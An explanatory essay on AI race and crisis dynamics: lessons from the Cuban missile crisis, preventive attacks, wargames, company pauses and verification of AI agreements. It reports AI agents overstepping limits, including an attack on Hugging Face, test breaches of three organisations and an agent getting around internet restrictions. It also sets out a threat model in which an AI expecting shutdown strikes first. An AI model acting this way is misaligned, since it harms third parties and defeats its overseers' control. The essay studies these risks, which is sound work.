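Leaders and scholars have drawn some practical rules from the Cuban missile crisis. The most general is to gain time. ExComm met in secret for almost a week before Kennedy announced the blockade, and he later said he would probably have chosen less wisely if he had been forced to act on the first day. Another rule is to prefer moves that can be reversed, such as a blockade, to those that can't, such as an attack that kills soldiers. A third is to leave the opponent a way out. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba from invasion, and he knew privately that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey.

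These rules can conflict. Taking time helped ExComm think, but it also let Soviet crews finish most of the medium-range missile sites before the crisis ended. Time might not help against an AI system that was copying itself across the internet. For the years before a crisis, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the same rules. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its leaders' long-term options open, whatever path AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

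AI could also take away the time that made the blockade possible. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide, and that weaker states might let computers control nuclear launches. There is a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand", a system built to help launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons would escalate a fight faster than people could stop it.

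Critics of the rules point out that Kennedy and Khrushchev might simply have been lucky. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missiles, later attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". He had an interest in saying so, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who had argued for the blockade, came to a similar view. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

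A single success is weak evidence that a strategy was safe. Suppose a historian initially thinks it equally likely that Kennedy's course carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war or a one-in-100 chance. Learning that there was no war should lower her confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 40%. The rules are still sensible, because it is easy to see how each one lowered the danger. But the danger may still have been very high, and a government should not enter an AI crisis believing that good management will get it out again.

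### Would a state attack a rival's AI project?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It is what the declining state chooses in the commitment problem. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper from 2025, developed a framework for judging how likely AGI is to provoke one. Four things matter:

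- how large, fast and lasting leaders expect the shift in power to be
- how well an attack or some other preventive measure would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is coming anyway

The numerical example already includes the first and third of these, as the fall from 50% to 20% and the losses of war. The other two also change the calculation. If bombing data centres would only delay a rival by six months, the attacker suffers the losses of war and still faces the decline. A leader who is sure that a stronger rival will attack has less to lose by fighting today.

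A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The state without AGI has more to fear, but a state with a temporary monopoly is also about to lose its advantage. It would know that the technology worked, and it might expect AGI to reduce its losses in an attack. The United States was in a comparable position with the atomic bomb until 1949, and although some Americans argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, their government did not start one.

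The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. As the newsletter Import AI points out, explaining to ministers how powerful AI may become could persuade them to take its risks seriously, but it could also make an attack look worthwhile.

Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about a preventive war. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them complacent about losing control of it but also less likely to attack a rival over it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They think the risk would rise if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. An AI race could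 also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because so many advanced chips come from there.

Katzke and Futerman are more worried, because an attack need not be an all-out war. A state could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that its rival would not risk nuclear war in reply. It would have to act before its rival finished the system, because once the system gave the rival a decisive advantage, deterrence would by definition no longer work. They argue that a state can race without a serious risk of such an attack only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project or think they can win the race themselves. Amodei's hope that AI could give democracies an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, is unlikely to have reassured the Chinese or Russian governments.

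The two views are more compatible than they appear. The table of war costs shows why a state would not start a nuclear war over AI but might launch a limited attack that it expected to lose little from. Leaders who order such an attack can misjudge the other side's response, as Kennedy's advisers feared when they discussed bombing Cuba. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) hope to use the threat of limited attacks as a deterrent.

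### What people do in AI crisis exercises

Nobody has yet faced a crisis between states over AGI, so researchers simulate such crises for people to practise on. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the institute has run hundreds of these simulations. In a typical one, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's most senior security advisers. They receive a briefing, discuss what to do, hear how events have developed and make a recommendation to the president.

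*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support. The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

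The players' advice depended heavily on which danger they feared more. Those who were mainly worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who stressed the threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which would have left less time to question whether they were right about that advantage.

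*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a game in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is behind it. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through networks around the world for unknown reasons. Many players thought the country could do little by then, and wished it had prepared backup communications, experts who could analyse an AI system quickly and a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down.

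If the players had retaliated against China in the first round, they would have started a conflict with a country that had not attacked them. A similar mistake could happen in reality. OpenAI did not order its agents to attack Hugging Face, but a foreign government hit by such an attack might have found that hard to believe.

These exercises have no opposing team making its own decisions, so they reveal more about what American advisers would want to know than about how a crisis would unfold. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game that does include rivals. Typically, four teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and technology companies. The companies usually end up racing each other, and they often assure governments that they care about safety while giving it a low priority. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use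 force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Players who disrupted the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

Games like this cannot show how likely an attack is. Players know that nobody will die, and people who have set aside an afternoon to play may want something to happen. But players repeatedly turn to preventive attack, including in a game about technology companies.

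### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Much of this theory developed around nuclear weapons, and writers on AI often borrow from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies develop most AI. It consists largely of software, which is hard to detect, and its future course is much less certain than that of nuclear weapons.

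People also disagree about what AI might do. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew roughly what a nuclear war would do, so each had reason to trust that the other wanted to avoid one. If an American president thought that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and a Chinese leader thought it would be a useful machine, neither could rely on fear to restrain the other.

Hatz replies that comparisons can be useful even where they fail. They supply concepts for describing rivalry and can show that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI. The Manhattan Project, for example, has led the philosopher Toby Ord to doubt that a country could keep a long lead in AI and use it for safety work at the end. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite very tight security, and Ord expects ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate.

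The most serious difference between an AI and a bomb is that an AI can make decisions. Rendall and colleagues suggest that an AI approaching superintelligence could be one side of a security dilemma. People would fear that it was about to become too powerful to stop, and the AI might expect them to shut it down before that happened. Both could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

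In the commitment problem, humanity would be the declining state. The AI might promise to leave us a share of the future, but nobody could enforce that promise once the AI was strong enough to break it. We might promise not to shut it down, but it could not be sure the next government would keep that promise. This argument assumes an AI with lasting goals that shutdown would frustrate, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. The AI would not need to hate anyone or be conscious.

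Few of the crisis rules would work against such an opponent. An AI has no cities to threaten. If it had spread copies of itself, there might be no single leader who could order a withdrawal, as Khrushchev did. Offering it a way out might still work, but only if we understood what it wanted.

AI advisers could also mislead leaders. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who thinks an AI programmed to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes in the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

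### A fixed limit or the least bad option

A nuclear regulator compares a risk with a limit set in advance, while a leader in a crisis compares it with the other options. Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war was thousands of times higher than the one in 10,000 a year that Britain tolerates for people living near a large industrial plant. A regulator would have refused permission for both the blockade and an air strike, but Kennedy had no safe option.

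The example below uses invented figures for three of his options. Each option has a drawback even if there is no war, such as a loss of influence, and carries some chance of nuclear war.

| Option | Cost without a war | Chance of nuclear war | Expected loss if war costs 1,000 | Expected loss if war costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the missiles | 100 | 4% | 140 | 500 |
| Blockade | 10 | 10% | 110 | 1,010 |
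| Air strike | 0 | 25% | 250 | 2,500 |

All three chances are far above the regulator's limit, so the limit cannot help Kennedy choose between the options. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000 points, he should choose the blockade, even though it is more likely to cause a war than leaving the missiles alone. If the loss is 10,000 points, he should leave the missiles alone. McNamara told ExComm on the first day that the missiles made little difference to the military balance, so it is reasonable to argue that Kennedy took too large a risk to remove them.

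Comparing options therefore does not guarantee caution. Unlike a fixed limit, it can let the danger from a rival justify almost any danger of one's own, as in Tan's "saviour premium", where each side hurries because it thinks the other is more careless. AI developers who judge a model's "marginal risk" against a competitor's already reason a little like this, even without a crisis such as a blockade.

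Leaders in a crisis also tend to treat their options as fixed. By October 1962, Kennedy could not undo the failed invasion of Cuba he had backed the year before or the decision to put American missiles in Turkey, both of which had helped cause the crisis. A regulator can act much earlier, when refusing one dangerous project still leaves a safe alternative.

The blockade crisis was over in less than a week, but an AI race could last for decades. Suppose a government accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe every year because the only alternative on its list carries a 3% chance. Over 20 years, its total risk is about 33% instead of 46%. The government makes the better choice every year, but its method gives it no way to recognize that 2% is too high and that it should look for another option.

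## What can one developer or country achieve by holding back alone?

A government or company that finds every other option too dangerous can hold back on its own, without anyone else's consent. The usual objection is that someone less careful will then build advanced AI first. That may be true, but a careful developer that competes also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which could make matters worse.

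### Staying out or taking part

Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to compete to build superintelligence. If it stays out, a rival will build it, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If it competes, it has a 50% chance of winning, and its own system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk is then 15%, so competing seems to lower the risk by 5 percentage points.

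But the company will also draw investment into the field and push its rivals to release sooner. If this haste adds 3 points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 18%, and taking part still helps. If it adds 7, the total is 22%, and the world would have been safer without the company. Taking part lowers the risk only if the haste adds less than 5 points.

That limit depends on how often the company would win and how careful it is. The table shows how many points of acceleration would cancel the benefit of taking part.

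| Company's chance of winning | Its own system carries a 5% risk | 10% risk | 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| One in two | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Three in four | 11.25 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

A company can't choose freely from this table, because it would usually have to take fewer precautions to win more often. If its chance of winning rose from a half to three quarters, but its own risk rose from 10% to 15%, the limit would fall from 5 points to 3.75.

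*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives another reason to take part. Amodei hopes that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. If this influence lowered the rivals' risk from 20% to 18%, the average would fall to 14%, and the limit on acceleration would rise to 6 points.

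Amodei concedes that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers far too weak. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the example is less influential. Suppose a company that stayed slightly behind won only one time in ten and reduced its rivals' risk to 19%. The average risk would be 18.1%, 1.9 points lower than without the company. Leading lowers the risk by 6 points, so it is better only if the extra acceleration it causes, compared with following, adds less than 4.1 points of risk.

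A company already at the front has caused some of the acceleration, and leaving would not undo it. In the first example, suppose the company has already added 6 points to the risk and would add one more by continuing. The risk is then 22% if it continues and 26% if it leaves. Someone could therefore believe the company should never have started and still want it to continue.

### How good is the evidence for these numbers?

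Nobody has measured how much safer one company's superintelligence would be than another's. Developers mostly judge this for themselves, and Tan notes that the heads of several rival companies each claim to be the better steward. Recent accidents do not suggest that companies differ widely in safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

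A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, supposes that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if anybody else does, which makes stopping alone a bad bet. However, the 80% applies only if Anthropic wins. If it has an even chance of winning, taking part means a 30% risk of things going badly instead of 40%, so it helps only if Anthropic's presence adds less than 10 percentage points to that risk. If other companies had a 75% chance of success instead of 60%, the limit would be 2.5 points. Both success rates are guesses, and whether taking part helps depends on the difference between them.

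It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic and OpenAI each have an even chance of winning. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judges that these two companies dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up.

The size of the acceleration is the least certain input. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint leads the other two to slow down, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. But the model assumes that all three laboratories are equally careful, so it leaves out the difference in care that is supposed to justify taking part. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is evidence of how quickly a leader can now move, but not of how much a leader speeds up the others.

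These inputs are too weak for the "someone less careful" argument to show that a particular company lowers the risk. To show that, the company would mainly have to prove that it is much more careful than its rivals.

### Should a country race to keep its lead?

Politicians use the same argument about countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if the country would probably win. They first summarize the arguments that supporters of racing make: a hostile state might otherwise reach AGI first and dominate everyone else, racing would bring the benefits of AI sooner, and safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work.

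On this view, a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser.

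| Our payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

In this table, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their case depends on a further claim, that a country's choice affects its rival's. If our racing is certain to make the rival race too, it brings us 1 point. Holding back brings 3 points multiplied by the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is better if that chance is above one third. This threshold is only an illustration, because they mean their numbers to show little more than the order of the outcomes.

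They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, a country could be wrong to join even a rival that is certain to race, if joining made extinction noticeably more likely.

They expect a race to be so dangerous partly because it leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful when competition keeps a developer from stopping in response to the results.

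Even if AI did exactly what its designers intended, other dangers would remain, such as a preventive war, a small group using AI to seize power, or a gradual transfer of control to machines without anyone choosing it. If five independent dangers each had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 14%, and eliminating one of them would lower it only to about 11.5%. Reducing several of the others would require laws and international agreements, which take time to make however fast computers are.

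Supporters of keeping a lead can reply that a country well ahead of its rival can slow down when its systems become dangerous, while a country that is level would fall behind if it did so. This is partly why Fist and colleagues want to extend America's lead over China. The country that holds back alone also has the worst outcome in the table above.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a useful lead would be hard to keep. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced states, they place AI companies at about level two or three. A rival could therefore steal the leading model, or sabotage the project if it thought it was losing. The leader might also need to be many generations ahead, not one, to dominate anybody. Very fast self-improvement could widen a small lead, but it would make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, as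 Katzke and Futerman also argue.

One argument for racing is that safety research needs advanced AI. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's dangers would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He now considers existing models a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong. If he is right, this argument is much weaker than it was in 2023.

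A country can also protect its lead by slowing its rivals. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. These measures do not require the United States to lower its own safety standards. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count attempts to slow a rival as part of racing, and Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America's monopoly.

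### How long could a leader pause?

If a rival is six months behind and keeps working at the leader's old speed, the leader can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before the rival catches up. Either way, it can delay its own progress by at most six months, the length of its lead. A rival that depends on copying might slow down once it had nothing new to copy, which would give the leader longer. But the leader could lose its whole lead at once if a rival stole its model.

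In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is arguing that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he has some reason to make the leads sound short. thezvi thinks the American lead over China is more comfortable than Amodei suggests.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. But his figures predate the current models, and the commenter with the 80% and 60% estimates thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind again as American ones have made distillation harder.

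Closed models, which people can use only through the developer, also score higher than open-weight models, which anyone can download. In late September, Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points. According to SiliconANGLE, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open-weight models in its comparison. Nobody can say with much confidence how many months behind that puts open models. A government that paused its own companies could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so progress in open models also limits what a pause can achieve.

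Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He estimates that a company acting alone could gain a few months, and that the American companies acting together could gain 6 to 12 months. Even one extra year would therefore use up the whole American lead over China, unless the United States lengthened that lead or China slowed down too.

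In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would give up some of the American lead for a chance of agreement, but keep enough of it to continue if the talks failed.

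### A promise that depended on the lead

Anthropic's safety framework included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, gave competition as the reason. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

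This exception follows from the argument about careless rivals, because a company with no lead gives up first place as soon as it stops. But it applies when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. If the leading companies are two months apart and each will pause only if it is six months ahead, none of them will pause, however alarming its own test results are.

The newsletter Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*, which proved premature. By the end of September, Anthropic had paused some of its work and OpenAI had done so more than once.

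| Company and month | What came before | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Some training of its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, and until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Its disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
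| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | All other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributed the September pause to the same incident. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

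These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work without an agreement or a law. However, each followed an incident, so they provide little evidence of whether a company would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused one. Competitors also kept going. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause. Google had surely planned the model long before, so the timing is only weak evidence of how rivals respond when one company stops.

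### An appeal to the whole industry

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked all the leading companies to slow down. Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had become much faster. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

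Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which requires it to give up some secrecy but does not slow it down, so it was not offering to fall behind alone.

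OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the appeal and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This illustrates the influence Amodei claims for his company, since its commitment drew a matching one from its main rival. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but thought companies were unlikely to slow their research, even if they could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from its misuse but does much less to slow a race, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

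President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. Seventeen days after the essay, he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord improves on a pledge by one company because the main American rivals accepted the same duties together, so none put itself at a disadvantage by signing. But it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and the reported duties do not include a limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

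### A delay without an accident

The clearest case of unilateral restraint so far is Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft before training anything more powerful, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

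UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers. A pause reduces a developer's lead, but if these measures make theft harder, they could offset some of that loss.

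Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, but far from all. Lifland expects it to make up nearly all. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If he is right, the delay adds little safety, but Anthropic also loses much less than six weeks of its technical lead.

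Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei would like a law to set the period at 60 to 90 days, at least at first. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much each version would delay two milestones, if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

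| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A short wait before every new model does more than a six-week delay to one model, because the lost time adds up. The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

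OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article, explains that a company could move up to a new level of capability only after showing that it had reliable safeguards against the dangers of that level. OpenAI wants the whole industry to share such rules, because otherwise careful companies would lose to reckless ones. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that new models require, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

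Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public, though a broker's recommendation and the shares' inclusion in an index may explain part of the rise. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down could even suit the companies, since each new model costs more than the last. If so, a short pause costs them less than its supporters and critics assume, and pausing is weaker evidence that a company would make a large sacrifice for safety.

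Some people doubt that the delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outside evaluators could settle the question if they could see what the company's computers were doing. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, but thezvi reports that the companies are not giving evaluators all the access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

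## Can rivals agree to slow down and check each other?

Outside evaluators might be able to convince the public that a company has paused. A rival government in a trust dilemma would want stronger proof before it held back too. Two governments that both want to slow down therefore need to verify each other's compliance, and how hard that is depends on what they have promised.

### What the two sides have to settle

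Rival countries could limit the number of advanced chips each owns, the size of any single training run, certain kinds of research, or the release of finished models. Chips and large training runs leave physical traces, so they are much easier to monitor than research, which may need only a few people and a modest computer. A limit on releases is easy to check, since anyone can see what a company sells, but a government could still use an unreleased model in secret.

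Limits on training usually cap the number of operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Suppose two countries ban any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The table shows how long a cheater would need to build the kind of model the ban is meant to prevent. The last column assumes that better algorithms halve the required computing power every year.

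| Chips at the secret site | Time needed when the ban starts | Time needed three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 year |

A site with 1,000 chips is too slow to be useful for cheating at first, but three years later it is practical. So negotiators also have to decide who may lower the limit and how fast.

Most limits burden one side more than the other. If American companies have 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 40, a freeze preserves the American lead, while a common ceiling of 40 takes 60 units from the Americans and none from the Chinese. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China to get both countries to slow down.

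The agreement must also specify which records each side keeps, who checks them and what happens after a breach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a deliberately demanding example. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and forbid undeclared ones. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records, which a jointly run secretariat would compare with inventories of chips. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for access. The two governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

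This scheme gives each side warning but lets both keep developing AI. But as Daley concedes, a leader who expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join, because warning the rival would weaken the leader's advantage.

### Finding a breach in time

Verification has to expose a breach before the cheater gains a useful advantage, and early enough for the other side to respond. American negotiators judged nuclear treaties by much the same test in the 1980s. Inspectors could therefore miss some breaches without much harm. For example, a hundred undeclared chips in a university basement might break a strict agreement without giving anyone a useful lead.

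Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to produce a useful lead. If inspectors take five months to find it and the other government takes four more to respond, the agreement works with three months to spare. If faster research cuts the project to six months, the same response comes three months too late.

METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress suggests this kind of speed-up may already have begun. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, notes that some critics attribute the gains to spending on computing power. If the critics are right, a small secret project would speed up much less than Anthropic has.

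Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the odds of discovery. If a cheater gains 100 points by succeeding and loses 100 if inspectors find the project in time, a better than even chance of discovery should deter it. If success is worth 1,000 points instead, the chance of discovery has to be above 91%. The simplest penalty is for the other side to resume its own development. That threat is credible, but by then the cheater has a head start, which is why hidden progress made restraint so fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

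### Three inspections or seven?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors had to be able to visit the site. By early 1963, Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

Each figure was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, as Daley explains, and neither came from a seismologist. Soviet leaders thought inspectors would spy, and Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to believe that the Soviet Union could not get away with cheating. Khrushchev also claimed that an American negotiator had said two to four inspections would be enough, but the negotiator denied this. The sides still disagreed about how inspections would work and about the wording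 of the treaty, so splitting the difference at five would not have settled everything.

To see why the numbers mattered, suppose instruments record 20 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance of catching at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
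| 2 | 28% | 59% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Neither number of inspections would reliably catch a single test, but seven would probably expose a series of five. That might have been good enough, because a country usually needs several tests to develop a new weapon. A single training run might give a country a dangerous AI system, but a run that lasts for months gives inspectors more than one chance to find it. If they have a 20% chance each month, they will find a six-month run about 74% of the time and a three-month run about 49%.

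In August 1963, the three governments signed a narrower treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each could detect such tests with its own instruments from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It did not ban underground tests, and both superpowers continued them for decades.

Fear helped too. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantial before the Cuban missile crisis, but within nine months of it the two countries had agreed on the treaty and a hotline between their capitals. The negotiators could also draw on almost five years of technical work, so governments that started from nothing after an AI crisis could hardly expect to finish in nine months.

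A similar partial agreement on AI would limit what a rival can see from outside, such as giant data centres, and leave out small-scale research. It would be easier to reach than a full ban, but research might shift to projects it doesn't cover, as nuclear testing moved underground. Underground testing at least spared the world most of the radioactive fallout, whereas AI research might become more dangerous if it moved to smaller and better-hidden projects.

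### What inspectors could use

No single method covers every way to cheat.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of advanced chips | Missing chips, and stocks too large for their declared purpose | What the chips are computing, and any chips that never entered the register | Technically simple, but the United States and China have no shared register |
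| Satellites and data-centre inspections | Large sites, new construction and undeclared equipment | Small or disguised sites | Satellites can do their part now, while inspectors need permission to enter |
| Monitoring of workloads | Training runs above the limit | Work on chips outside the system | Operators can supply ordinary logs, but proof that reveals no secrets is less mature |
| Intelligence | Hidden projects and leaders' intentions | Well-guarded projects | States already use it, with uncertain coverage |
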